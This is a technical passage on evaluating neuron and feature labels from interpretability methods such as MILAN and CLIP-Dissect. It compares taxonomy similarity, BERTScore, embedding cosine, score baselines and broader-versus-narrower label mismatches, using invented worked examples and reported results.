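Synonym lists and containment give yes/no answers. A taxonomy can give partial credit, because it arranges concepts in a tree in which each one is a kind of the concept above it. WordNet links its synsets in this way. A common measure comes from Wu and Palmer (1994), in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$, it starts from the most specific concept that lies above both of them (or is one of them):

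$$\mathrm{sim}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{2N_3}{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_3}$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of steps from $C_1$ and $C_2$ up to the shared concept, and $N_3$ is the number of steps from there to the top of the tree. The score is 1 for identical concepts and 0 for concepts that share only the top.

The unit with the reference "road transport" is an example. The small tree below is invented, but it separates activities from physical objects, as WordNet does.

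```
entity
├── activity
│   └── transport
│       ├── road transport
│       └── air transport
└── object
    └── vehicle
        └── ground vehicle
            └── bus
```

| Label | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "transport" | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| "air transport" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| "ground vehicle" | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "bus" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The best label scores zero, while the plainly wrong one scores 0.67. The formula has worked as intended, but transport is an activity and a vehicle is an object, so their only common ancestor is the top of the taxonomy. If the annotator had written "road vehicle", which would sit just below "ground vehicle", the same label would have scored 6/7, or 0.86, for the same unit.

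Scores also depend on how finely the tree divides a subject. Two concepts directly below the same parent score $N_3/(N_3+1)$, which is 0.67 if the parent is two steps from the top and 0.91 if it is ten steps down. Mistaking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier could therefore lower the score very little, even in a test of whether a labeller can tell breeds apart. A single cut-off for "correct" would be stricter for some subjects than for others.

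Taxonomies work best for nouns. Wu and Palmer devised their measure to help translate English verbs into Chinese, but they found verbs hard to fit into one tree because a verb such as "hit" involves motion, force and contact. They therefore placed each verb in several trees and took a weighted sum of the similarities. *Neural Semantic Parsing with Extremely Rich Symbolic Meaning Representations* (2024) also reports that similarities from WordNet's taxonomy are inaccurate for words other than nouns, so labels such as "running" or "striped" are likely to get less reliable scores than "bus".

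### Where the repairs fail

**Words with several senses.** ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023) points out that a method that uses only the name will treat them identically. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) found that 38% of ImageNet classes share at least one name with another class. A labeller that returned "crane" for both units would get two exact matches, but a reader could not tell which unit was for the bird and which was for the machine. *NamedMask* (2022) renamed the classes "crane bird" and "tower crane", which makes the references clear, but the label "crane" then fails exact match on both. WordNet has a separate entry for each sense, but a one-word label does not indicate which entry it belongs to. If the scoring program tries every sense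 and keeps the highest score, "crane" gets full marks for both classes.

**Class names that overlap.** In American English, "weasel" often means the whole weasel family, including minks, polecats and ferrets. ImageNet has separate classes for all of these, so "weasel" is a defensible label for the mink unit, but it fails exact match and isn't on the mink's synonym list. Class names also don't always fit the pictures. Kisel and colleagues report that nearly all the pictures in the "black-footed ferret" class show domestic ferrets. The output unit for that class has presumably learned to detect domestic ferrets, but the label "domestic ferret" would fail exact match.

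A label can be a phrase that no taxonomy contains. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, MILAN labelled one unit "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". WordNet has no entry for that phrase, and no synonym list is likely to match it with "upper edges of wide things". A program could look up the words one by one, but this ignores how they fit together. Another unit in the same paper activates on grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. A word-by-word comparison would give the label "animals near grass" full marks because it has the same words as "grass near animals", even though it describes a unit that activates on the animals. Embedding similarity compares whole phrases, so it doesn't need a dictionary entry.

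Synonym lists can accept wrong labels for units that respond to a word and not its meaning. If the reference for Meng and colleagues' "sometimes" feature is the word itself, a synonym list would wrongly accept "occasionally", which would lead a reader to expect activation on the wrong word. Exact match would reject it. Even normalising can cause false matches, since a feature might activate on a word only when it has a capital letter.

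Image models can have a similar problem, because some of their units respond to writing in a picture. Suppose a unit activates on photographs of dogs and a labeller calls it "the word 'dog' on signs". The label is wrong, but it passes the containment test because it contains the reference "dog". A more explicit reference, such as "photographs of dogs" or "the printed word 'dog'", would distinguish the animal from the word.

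## Embedding similarity between label and reference

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, a vector called the text's *embedding*. After training, it tends to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so comparing two embeddings gives a graded score of how similar the texts are. Researchers have scored labels this way with two measures, embedding cosine and BERTScore. Embedding cosine compares one vector for the whole label with one for the whole reference, while BERTScore compares the two texts word by word.

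### The formulas, with a worked example

If $E(\ell)$ and $E(r)$ are the vectors for the label and the reference, their embedding cosine is

$$\cos(\ell, r) = \frac{E(\ell)\cdot E(r)}{\lVert E(\ell)\rVert\,\lVert E(r)\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors, not on their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

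*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a measure for grading machine translations and image captions. Earlier measures mostly counted shared words and phrases. With "people like foreign cars" as the reference, two of them (BLEU and METEOR) score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore instead gives each token a vector that depends on the rest of the text, so "crane" gets different vectors in "crane bird" and "tower crane". It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text.

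Let $x_i$ be the vectors for the reference's tokens and $y_j$ those for the label's tokens, all scaled to length one, so that $x_i \cdot y_j$ is a cosine. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \max_j\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\ell|}\sum_j \max_i\, x_i\cdot y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $|r|$ and $|\ell|$ are the numbers of tokens. Recall ($R$) is low when the label leaves out part of the reference. Precision ($P$) is low when the label contains something the reference lacks. $F_1$ combines the two.

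The unit with the reference "road transport" can serve as an example. The similarities below are invented.

| Word in the reference | "ground" | "vehicles" | "air" | "transport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "road" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| "transport" | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

For the label "ground vehicles", the best match for "road" is "ground" (0.80) and the best match for "transport" is "vehicles" (0.88), so recall is 0.84. The same pairs match in the other direction, so precision and $F_1$ are also 0.84.

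For "air transport", the best match for both reference words is "transport", with similarities of 0.78 and 0.98, which gives a recall of 0.88. Precision is the average of 0.72 and 0.98, or 0.85, and $F_1$ is 0.86. The wrong label therefore scores slightly higher than the good one. Different similarities could reverse the order, but a word that occurs in both texts will usually have a similarity close to 1, and a synonym can hardly score higher than that.

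Real BERTScores seldom come anywhere near 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They scored a million pairs of random sentences for each language and encoder, took the average as a baseline $b$, and computed

$$\hat{F}_1 = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

$P$ and $R$ are rescaled the same way. With an invented baseline of 0.60, the rescaled scores are 0.60 for "ground vehicles" and 0.66 for "air transport". Rescaling makes scores easier to read but cannot change their order, because $b$ is the same for every label.

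### MILAN's scores and the penalty for logical formulas

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports the 2022 test of MILAN, which used BERTScore as its main measure. The researchers trained MILAN on the crowd captions for all but one network, then scored its labels for the one left out. They compared MILAN with Network Dissection, with the captioning model alone (MILAN without the penalty for stock phrases), and with Compositional Explanations, which joins concepts from a fixed list with AND, OR and NOT.

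| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

MILAN scored highest on all four networks. Its scores also exceeded those between different people's captions of the same unit (0.17 to 0.27), and it beat the captioning model by 0.01 to 0.08.

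The scores for Compositional Explanations are surprisingly low, given that its formulas can express more than Network Dissection's one-word labels. The 2022 paper gives two reasons. First, Compositional Explanations drew on a fixed set of annotated images with a smaller vocabulary, while Network Dissection used several image-segmentation models that recognise many more concepts. Second, the formulas were complex, with up to two logical connectives, which lowered their precision.

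The second reason concerns the label's form. In the invented example, the formula "ground vehicles AND NOT trains" describes the road-transport unit better than "ground vehicles" does, but it scores lower. Suppose the best matches for "and", "not" and "trains" are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.74. Recall stays at 0.84, but precision drops to 0.73 and $F_1$ to 0.78, and the rescaled score falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

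In this example, the label's form lowers its score by a quarter, far less than a fall to 0.01. Real formulas may lose more, because they look even less like the short phrases that crowd workers wrote. The 2022 paper does not say whether it rescaled its BERTScores, but values this low suggest that it did. If so, 0.01 means that the formulas resembled the captions barely more than two random sentences resemble each other. A method that selects concepts by their overlap with the unit's active regions seems unlikely to be that uninformative, so form probably accounts for much of the gap. Rewriting the formulas as ordinary phrases and scoring them again would show how much.

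Zhang and colleagues also let users give rare words more weight. The weight of a token $w$ is its inverse document frequency,

$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log \frac{\text{number of references that contain } w}{\text{number of references}}$$

with a small correction for tokens that no reference contains. This would help the formulas only in part. "And" is common in captions and would count for little, but people rarely write "not" when they describe pictures, so "not" would count for a lot.

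$F_1$ may also not be the right version for labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for machine translation, where it was the most reliable. On image captions, which resemble unit labels more closely, they compared the scores of 12 captioning systems with the share of each system's captions that people rated as good as human ones or better. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for $F_1$ and −0.11 for precision, a wide gap even though 12 systems is a small sample. A true detail that appears in none of the reference captions can lower a caption's precision.

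Later labellers scored only slightly higher than MILAN on BERTScore. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeViL*, trained two captioning systems on the same crowd captions and averaged the results over the 2022 paper's 13 tests. MILAN scored 0.362, ClipCap 0.381 and DeViL 0.382. Two older measures, which reward shared words and phrases, separated ClipCap and DeViL much more clearly. BLEU rose from 3.99 to 6.28 and CIDEr from 25.1 to 33.7. Dani and colleagues suggest that small differences in BERTScore can still indicate a reliable ranking. That may hold for the difference between MILAN and the other two, but 0.001 is weak evidence for ranking DeViL above ClipCap.

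### CLIP-Dissect's test on ImageNet classes

Oikarinen and Weng used embedding cosine to compare CLIP-Dissect with earlier labellers on the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier, with the class names as references. They computed each cosine twice, once with CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on images and their captions, and once with all-mpnet-base-v2 ("mpnet"), which was trained on text alone.

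| Labeller | Images | Candidate labels | CLIP cosine | mpnet cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden concepts | 0.6929 | 0.2952 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | Open text | 0.7080 | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden concepts | 0.7393 | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.7456 | 0.4161 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.7661 | 0.4696 |
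| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.7900 | 0.5257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.9902 | 0.9746 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.7300 | 0.3664 |

**The encoder changes the ranking.** MILAN beats Network Dissection by 0.015 with the CLIP encoder and loses to it by 0.016 with mpnet. The labels are the same in both columns, so the reversal comes entirely from the scoring. The Broden concepts and the 3,000 common words also swap ranks. The differences are small and the test probably cannot separate either pair, although a paper that used only one encoder would have reported a winner.

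The list of candidate labels affects the similarity score more than the labelling method does. With the CLIP encoder, CLIP-Dissect's score rises from 0.7900 to 0.9902 when the class names replace the 20,000 common words as candidates and the units and matching method stay the same. That gain of 0.20 is twice the difference between Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect with common words. No single common word can reach a cosine of 1 with a name such as "great white shark".

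In *Describe-and-Dissect*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) tested their own labeller on the same 1,000 units but left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, because they thought methods that choose labels from a list have an unfair advantage when the list includes the right answer or something close to it. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) captions the unit's exemplars, has GPT-3.5 propose five concepts that the captions share, and keeps the concept whose generated images activate the unit most. It beat MILAN by 0.7598 to 0.7080 with the CLIP encoder and by 0.4588 to 0.2788 with mpnet.

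The two papers report identical figures for MILAN, so DnD's scores can be compared with CLIP-Dissect's. CLIP-Dissect with the 20,000 common words scores higher than DnD under both encoders. However, the references here are short nouns, which suits CLIP-Dissect because it also returns short nouns. The result does not show that CLIP-Dissect is better at labelling hidden units, since one word may not be enough to describe them.

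**Cosine can hide differences in accuracy.** *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a new rule for matching concepts to units in CLIP-Dissect with the original rule. Averaged over four sets of images, the mpnet cosines were practically equal, at 0.4523 for the new rule and 0.4525 for the original. The new rule gave the exact class name for 63% of units, and the original for 77%. Part of this contrast comes from the set-up, since the cosines used the 20,000 common words and the accuracies used the class names. With the common words, both rules mostly return a word close in meaning to the correct one, so their cosines are about the same.

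A wrong class name can also get about the same CLIP cosine as a reasonable one-word description, which the averages don't show. When CLIP-Dissect chose from the list of class names, its label matched the reference exactly for 95% of the units. If each of those matches has a cosine of 1 with the CLIP encoder, the other 5% must average about 0.80 for the overall mean to be 0.9902. That is slightly more than the mean of 0.79 for all the labels from the 20,000 common words. With mpnet, the wrong 5% average about 0.49, a little less than the 0.53 for the common words. The mistakes were probably near misses, such as one breed of terrier for another.

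The same calculation can be done for the Places365 units, where both methods chose from Broden's concepts. CLIP-Dissect had the higher mean similarity with mpnet (0.7024 against 0.6697), but only because it got more units exactly right. Its wrong labels averaged about 0.29, compared with about 0.41 for Network Dissection. These two averages are not fully comparable, because CLIP-Dissect mislabeled fewer units and those may have been the harder ones.

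When CLIP both chooses and scores the labels, the same mistake can affect both steps. Oikarinen and Weng describe an early-layer unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "zebra", although it probably just detects stripes. If CLIP confuses the two because zebras and stripes appear together in its training data, its text encoder may also give the two words similar embeddings, and the wrong label would score only slightly lower than the right one.

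The mpnet results are a useful check because mpnet was not used to choose the labels. CLIP-Dissect also leads Network Dissection and MILAN under mpnet, by a wider margin, so its first place does not depend on the shared encoder. Some of these researchers averaged the two cosines in other experiments, but this is a weaker safeguard because the average mostly follows mpnet. Between the lowest-scoring method and CLIP-Dissect with 20,000 words, the mpnet values differ by 0.25 and the CLIP values by only 0.10.

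### Why the scale has no natural zero

Network Dissection got cosines of 0.69 and 0.30 for the same labels. The first looks like a fairly good match and the second like a poor one, but either number means little until we know what unrelated texts would score.

According to BERTScore's own release notes, reproduced on the package-tracking site PyUp, good and bad examples get very similar scores with the encoder RoBERTa. In the documentation copied in CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, the same example sentences score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after it. These figures imply a baseline of about 0.83, so nearly all the useful variation in raw scores lies between 0.83 and 1.

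Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the geometry the encoder has learned. Many encoders do not spread their vectors evenly in all directions, a property known as *anisotropy*. A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose every text's vector has a part $v$ that depends on its meaning and a part $u$ that all texts share, with $u$ perpendicular to every $v$ and all of them of length one:

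$$E(t) = \sqrt{1-c^2}\;v_t + c\,u$$

The cosine between two texts is then

$$\cos(\ell, r) = (1-c^2)\,(v_\ell\cdot v_r) + c^2$$

If $c^2 = 0.7$, two texts with unrelated meanings ($v_\ell\cdot v_r = 0$) have a cosine of 0.7, and two moderately related ones ($v_\ell\cdot v_r = 0.3$) have a cosine of 0.79. Subtracting a baseline of $b = c^2$ and dividing by $1-b$, as in BERTScore's rescaling, recovers $v_\ell\cdot v_r$.

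CLIP's training does little to prevent such a shared part. It raises the cosine between a picture and its own caption and lowers the cosine between the picture and other captions, but never compares one caption with another. If $u$ is also perpendicular to every picture's vector, adding it to the captions multiplies every picture–caption cosine by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which a scaling constant learned during training can cancel. The model would then match pictures to captions exactly as well as before, but the cosines between captions would all be higher. The cosine between two labels is therefore partly a by-product of training CLIP to match pictures with captions.

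The baseline has to come from texts like the ones in the test. Bai and colleagues report BERTScores of 0.8206 for MILAN and 0.8286 for DnD on the ImageNet output units, far above MILAN's 0.31 to 0.38 in the 2022 paper. If they used the encoder behind the 0.83 baseline, rescaling would turn the two scores into about −0.06 and −0.02, slightly worse than random sentences. The labels were surely better than random. The 0.83 baseline comes from pairs of full sentences, but the references here are class names of one or two words, and comparing texts of such different lengths can give a different baseline.

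A fairer baseline reuses the labels and references from the test itself. For $n$ units, each label is scored against every reference except its own:

$$b = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} s(\ell_i, r_j)$$

Shuffling the labels among units keeps the labeller's vocabulary, style and typical length, and removes only the connection between label and unit. Oikarinen and Weng do not report cosines for shuffled labels, so it is unclear how far Network Dissection's 0.6929 is above what its labels would score after shuffling.

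A result from Bai and colleagues shows why this baseline should use each labeller's own labels. They gave every unit in MILANNOTATIONS the same label, "depictions", and this scored higher on similarity to the crowd captions than any labeller they tested. They attribute this to noise and disagreement in the captions, which raise the scores of generic descriptions. Lily Weng Lab concludes on its project web page, *Quantitative Evaluations*, that the captions are not a reliable basis for comparing methods.

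The captions are probably not the only cause, since averaging cosines favours generic labels in any case. If every reference vector $r_i$ has length one and $\bar{r}$ is their mean, a constant label with vector $\ell$ of length one has an average cosine of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell\cdot r_i = \ell\cdot\bar{r} \leq \lVert\bar{r}\rVert$$

The best constant label points in the same direction as the mean reference embedding. Its score, $\lVert\bar{r}\rVert$, is roughly the square root of the average cosine between two references when there are many of them. If two random references have an average cosine of 0.25, a constant label can reach 0.50 with no information about any unit. There may be no English phrase that points in exactly this direction, but a vague word such as "depictions" may come close.

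When the references are shuffled, the constant label "depictions" scores the same against the wrong references as against the right ones, so it has no advantage over its own baseline. A baseline from random sentences would not have revealed this, because "depictions" is closer to picture captions than a random sentence is.

Another solution is to use cosine only to rank candidates, since a ranking has a known chance level. Oikarinen and Weng did this in a different experiment. For each picture, they took the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the classifier's answer, looked up its label, and guessed the class whose name was closest to that label. The guess was right for 10.3% of the pictures with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. A random guess among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so all three sets of labels carried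 information. The highest score that accurate labels could reach is unknown, because the unit with the largest contribution often has a role other than detecting the class.

### Associated words, opposites and negation

A baseline fixes the bottom of the scale. It does not make a high score mean that two texts name the same thing.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* lists real examples from a program that used cosine similarity to filter concepts. GPT-3 had suggested 177 concepts for distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. The program averaged the cosine similarities from CLIP and mpnet and deleted any concept that scored above 0.85 against a class name, then any that scored above 0.9 against another concept.

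| Deleted text | Text it was too close to | Cut-off | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cars" | "automobile" | 0.85 | Same thing |
| "truck driver" | "truck" | 0.85 | Associated |
| "animal" | "dog" | 0.85 | Broader |
| "the ocean" | "the sea" | 0.9 | Same thing |
| "a gasoline station" | "a gas station" | 0.9 | Same thing |
| "a strong engine" | "an engine" | 0.9 | Narrower |
| "a large boxy body" | "a large body" | 0.9 | Narrower |
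| "a large, muscular body" | "a large body" | 0.9 | Narrower |

Deleting "truck driver" did no harm there, because the aim was to remove anything that might reveal the class. But if the same cut-off were used to test whether a label is correct, it would accept "truck driver" for a unit that detects trucks, and a reader who trusted the label would expect the unit to respond to people in truck cabs. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 still accepts pairs that differ in a detail. "A large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" both count as duplicates of "a large body", though the first presumably came from a list about trucks and the second from one about animals.

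The confusion follows from how encoders are trained. The kind of encoder used in BERTScore mostly learns to fill in missing words, so words that fit the same gaps get similar vectors. The mpnet encoder is trained to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, including questions and their answers. CLIP learns from images and their captions, and a caption that mentions a truck driver usually accompanies a picture of a truck. All three learn from things that go together, which include trucks and their drivers as well as synonyms. The same effect is likely to raise the score of "traffic jams" as a label for the road-transport unit.

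Opposites are a particular problem because they appear in similar contexts. "The top of the box" and "the bottom of the box" are equally ordinary phrases, so an encoder is unlikely to place "top" and "bottom" far apart. Even if it did, BERTScore could still give the wrong label a high score. Suppose the reference is "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" and the label is "the bottom boundaries of horizontal objects". Five of the six words are identical. If each of those has a similarity of 0.98 and "bottom" has a best match of only 0.60, the level of unrelated words in the invented example, $F_1$ is still 0.92. A correct paraphrase that shares no words with the reference would be unlikely to score higher.

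Negation works the same way. With the invented numbers, the label "not road transport" has a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.85, because only "not" lacks a good match. Its $F_1$ is 0.91, well above the 0.84 for "ground vehicles", although it excludes everything the unit responds to. In practice, "not" would also change the vectors of nearby words and lower the score somewhat. A single vector for the whole text doesn't represent "not" separately, so the word's effect depends on whether the encoder was trained to distinguish texts that differ by it.

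Zhang and colleagues tested how well BERTScore handles word order, using pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but mean different things. They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a pair that was not a paraphrase, where guessing would give 50%. BERTScore's rate was 76% on ordinary pairs of questions and 69% on pairs with swapped words, while BLEU's fell from 71% to 53%. Contextual vectors therefore register word order, but not reliably, and "animals near grass" would probably still score highly against "grass near animals".

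Adding words to a label tends to raise its BERTScore recall and lower its precision. Recall can hardly fall, because each word in the reference keeps its old match and may gain a better one. A label that listed every kind of vehicle would have high recall for "road transport". Such a list would have low precision, but a correct detail also lowers precision if the annotator left it out. This tradeoff matters for MILAN, whose labels averaged 2.7 words against 4.5 for the crowd captions, because a short, safe label avoids the loss of precision that a more specific one risks.

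The encoders in these tests date from 2019 to 2021, and newer ones may handle opposites and negation better. Before scoring labels with a current encoder, researchers can test it on a sample of the references. For each reference, they write a true paraphrase that shares few words with it and three wrong versions, one that replaces a word with its opposite, one that adds "not", and one that names something associated instead. The share of references for which the paraphrase outscores all three wrong versions estimates how far the encoder can be trusted on that set of units.

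## Labels that are broader or narrower than the reference

A label and a reference have a *granularity mismatch* when they name the same thing at different levels of generality. For example, "transport" is too broad a label for a road-transport unit, and "road transport" is too narrow for a unit that responds to all transport. The cosine between the two texts is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish these errors. A scorer can compare the inputs that each text describes to see which is broader, and by how much.

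### Precision and recall of a label

Let $A_\ell$ be the set of inputs that fit the label and $A_r$ the set that fit the reference. The label is broader if $A_\ell$ contains all of $A_r$ and more, and narrower if $A_r$ contains all of $A_\ell$ and more. Two fractions measure the mismatch:

$$P = \frac{|A_\ell \cap A_r|}{|A_\ell|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A_\ell \cap A_r|}{|A_r|}$$

Precision ($P$) falls when the label covers inputs that the reference excludes, and recall ($R$) falls when it misses inputs that the reference includes.

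Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show transport. Of those 100, 40 show road transport and 20 show air transport. Ten of the road transport images show buses. The reference is "road transport".

| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "road transport" | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "transport" | 100 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| "buses" | 10 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| "air transport" | 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

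The near miss scores zero because no image fits both texts, however similar their wording. A person or a model must decide which images fit each text, but the comparison does not use the unit's activations. Replacing $A_r$ with the images that activate the unit gives behaviour-based scores from the same formulas.

The scores depend on which images are in the collection. If it had 400 images of transport, of which 40 still showed road transport, the precision of "transport" would drop to 0.10 and its $F_1$ to 0.18, below the score for "buses". If all the transport in the collection was on roads, "transport" would have a precision and $F_1$ of 1. An exemplar set is an extreme case. If all 15 pictures show cars and lorries, "transport" and "road transport" fit every one of them, so neither a labeller nor an annotator can tell from the pictures alone which is right.

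Some scores for this comparison favour one kind of error. Accuracy, the share of images on which label and reference agree, is 0.94 for "transport" and 0.97 for "buses", but a label that fitted no image would get 0.96. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in many behaviour-based scores when they altered the concept marks. Adding false marks, which imitates a label that is too broad, did not lower recall for any unit. Removing true marks, which imitates a label that is too narrow, lowered precision for only 46% of real units and accuracy for 24%. Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, among them correlation, $F_1$ and intersection over union. Correlation also failed when half of the test inputs came from the unit's strongest activations, because that sample contains too few of the inputs that would show that a label is too broad.

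### Why a single similarity score hides the error

Swapping the label and the reference swaps precision and recall but leaves $F_1$ unchanged. If 16 of the 40 road images show cars, the label "cars" has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.4 and an $F_1$ of 0.57, the same $F_1$ as "transport". Embedding cosine is also symmetric, so even with a better encoder it could not distinguish a broader label from a narrower one. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) describes an ideal symmetric measure that gives 1 to paraphrases, 0 to unrelated pairs and 0.5 to pairs in which only one text implies the other. Even this measure cannot show which text is broader.

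Labels that are too broad mislead people in different ways from labels that are too narrow. An engineer who wants to switch off the road-transport unit would expect side effects on aircraft that never appear if it were labelled "transport", and would miss real effects on cars and lorries if it were labelled "buses". "Buses" is also the worse label for someone searching a catalogue for units that respond to lorries. They will probably open a unit labelled "transport" and soon notice that it doesn't respond to ships, but will skip one labelled "buses". For predicting activations on the 1,000 images, however, "transport" is worse, with 60 wrong answers compared with 30 for "buses".

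Labels are often too broad or too narrow, and labellers differ in which error they tend to make. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that descriptions of SAE features tend to be too broad. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that MILAN and similar methods often miss broad concepts and return labels that are too narrow. A labeller that tends to be too broad and one that tends to be too narrow could get the same average similarity score.

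### Partial labels and other levels of description

A label that names only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts can look like a narrow label. If 30 images show dog faces and 10 show cupcakes, the label "cupcakes" for the neuron that responds to both has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the same scores as "buses" in the earlier example. Oikarinen and colleagues count such labels as too specific.

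A reader who sees the label "buses" might guess that the unit also responds to lorries, but would not guess dog faces from "cupcakes". There is also no ordinary term that covers both dog faces and cupcakes, as "road transport" covers buses and lorries. The score also depends on how common each concept is in the images. The label "dog faces" has an $F_1$ of 0.86, which looks good even though the label misses one of the two concepts the unit responds to.

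A simple remedy is to compute recall separately for each concept in the reference. The label "dog faces" then scores 1 for dog faces and 0 for cupcakes, which makes the omission visible. The reference must list its concepts for this to work, and the comparison is easier if the label does too. Ma and colleagues propose a structured label format with separate components, which would suit this comparison.

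A label can also describe a different property of the same inputs, such as their colour when the reference names an object. Suppose the reference is "fire engines" and the label is "red things". If 18 of 20 fire engines in the collection are red, and 60 images show something red, the label has a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.90. Red things are not a more general kind of fire engine, so the label and the reference are competing explanations of what the unit detects, even though the scores suggest a label that is too broad. Comparing the two texts cannot show which explanation is right, but running a red apple and a yellow fire engine through the network would help to decide.

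Sometimes descriptions at different levels are both partly right. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) describes one neuron in a bird classifier twice, once using shapes, colours and species and once using bird parts. An explanation that could draw on both sets of concepts fitted the neuron's activations best. If an annotator had written about parts and a labeller about colours, low similarity between their descriptions would not have meant that either was wrong.

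A language-model feature can often be described at two levels, as responding to a word or to its meaning. Meng and colleagues give the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as "energetic social activities and atmospheres" and SAEVerbalizer as "lively atmosphere". The word that activated it most was always "lively", whether the passage was about a debate, music or a place. SAEVerbalizer's label looks like a narrower version of the Neuronpedia reference, but both may be at the wrong level if the feature responds to the word itself.

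### Hierarchical precision and recall

Where a taxonomy is available, a scorer can find the direction of a mismatch without any images. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, do this for models that name the object in a picture. Let $\mathrm{anc}(v)$ be the set that contains concept $v$ and everything above it, up to the top of the tree. Hierarchical precision and recall for one label are

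$$hP = \frac{|\mathrm{anc}(\ell) \cap \mathrm{anc}(r)|}{|\mathrm{anc}(\ell)|}, \qquad hR = \frac{|\mathrm{anc}(\ell) \cap \mathrm{anc}(r)|}{|\mathrm{anc}(r)|}$$

Suppose the reference is "road vehicle", in a tree that runs from "entity" to "object" to "vehicle" to "road vehicle" to "bus". "Aircraft" is another kind of vehicle in the tree.

| Label | $hP$ | $hR$ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vehicle" | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Broader |
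| "bus" | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Narrower |
| "aircraft" | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | On another branch |

Hierarchical precision is easy to confuse with set-based precision, but a label that is broader than the reference scores perfectly on the first and low on the second. Suppose the reference is "road vehicle" and the label is "vehicle". Hierarchical precision is the share of the categories implied by the label that also apply to the reference, and "vehicle" implies nothing false about a road vehicle. Set-based precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label that also fit the reference, and many vehicles are not road vehicles. A paper that reports "high precision" without specifying which kind could therefore mean that its labels are cautious or that they are narrow.

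Both $hP$ and $hR$ have to be reported, because the label "entity" always has an $hP$ of 1, and the harmonic mean of the two values doesn't show whether a label is broader or narrower than the reference. For a single pair, that mean is the Wu–Palmer similarity, counting nodes instead of steps. The wrong label "aircraft" also scores fairly high, as near misses do in any measure based on shared ancestors.

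Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested whether ordinary text similarities contain this information. They drew pairs of names from a taxonomy of species and a taxonomy of general concepts from the database Wikidata, then measured how closely each similarity's ranking of the pairs matched the rankings given by $hP$ and $hR$. For $hR$, they used only pairs in which one name was an ancestor of the other, so a good measure's score would fall steadily as the ancestor became broader. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's $\tau$), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

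| Similarity | Species, $hP$ | Species, $hR$ | Wikidata, $hP$ | Wikidata, $hR$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| mpnet cosine | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| CLIP text cosine | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Oikarinen and Weng used the mpnet encoder to score CLIP-Dissect. The low correlations for mpnet suggest that a higher cosine similarity is weak evidence that a label is at the right level of specificity. Species names are unusually hard for these encoders because many are rare, but the results on the Wikidata concepts are not much better.

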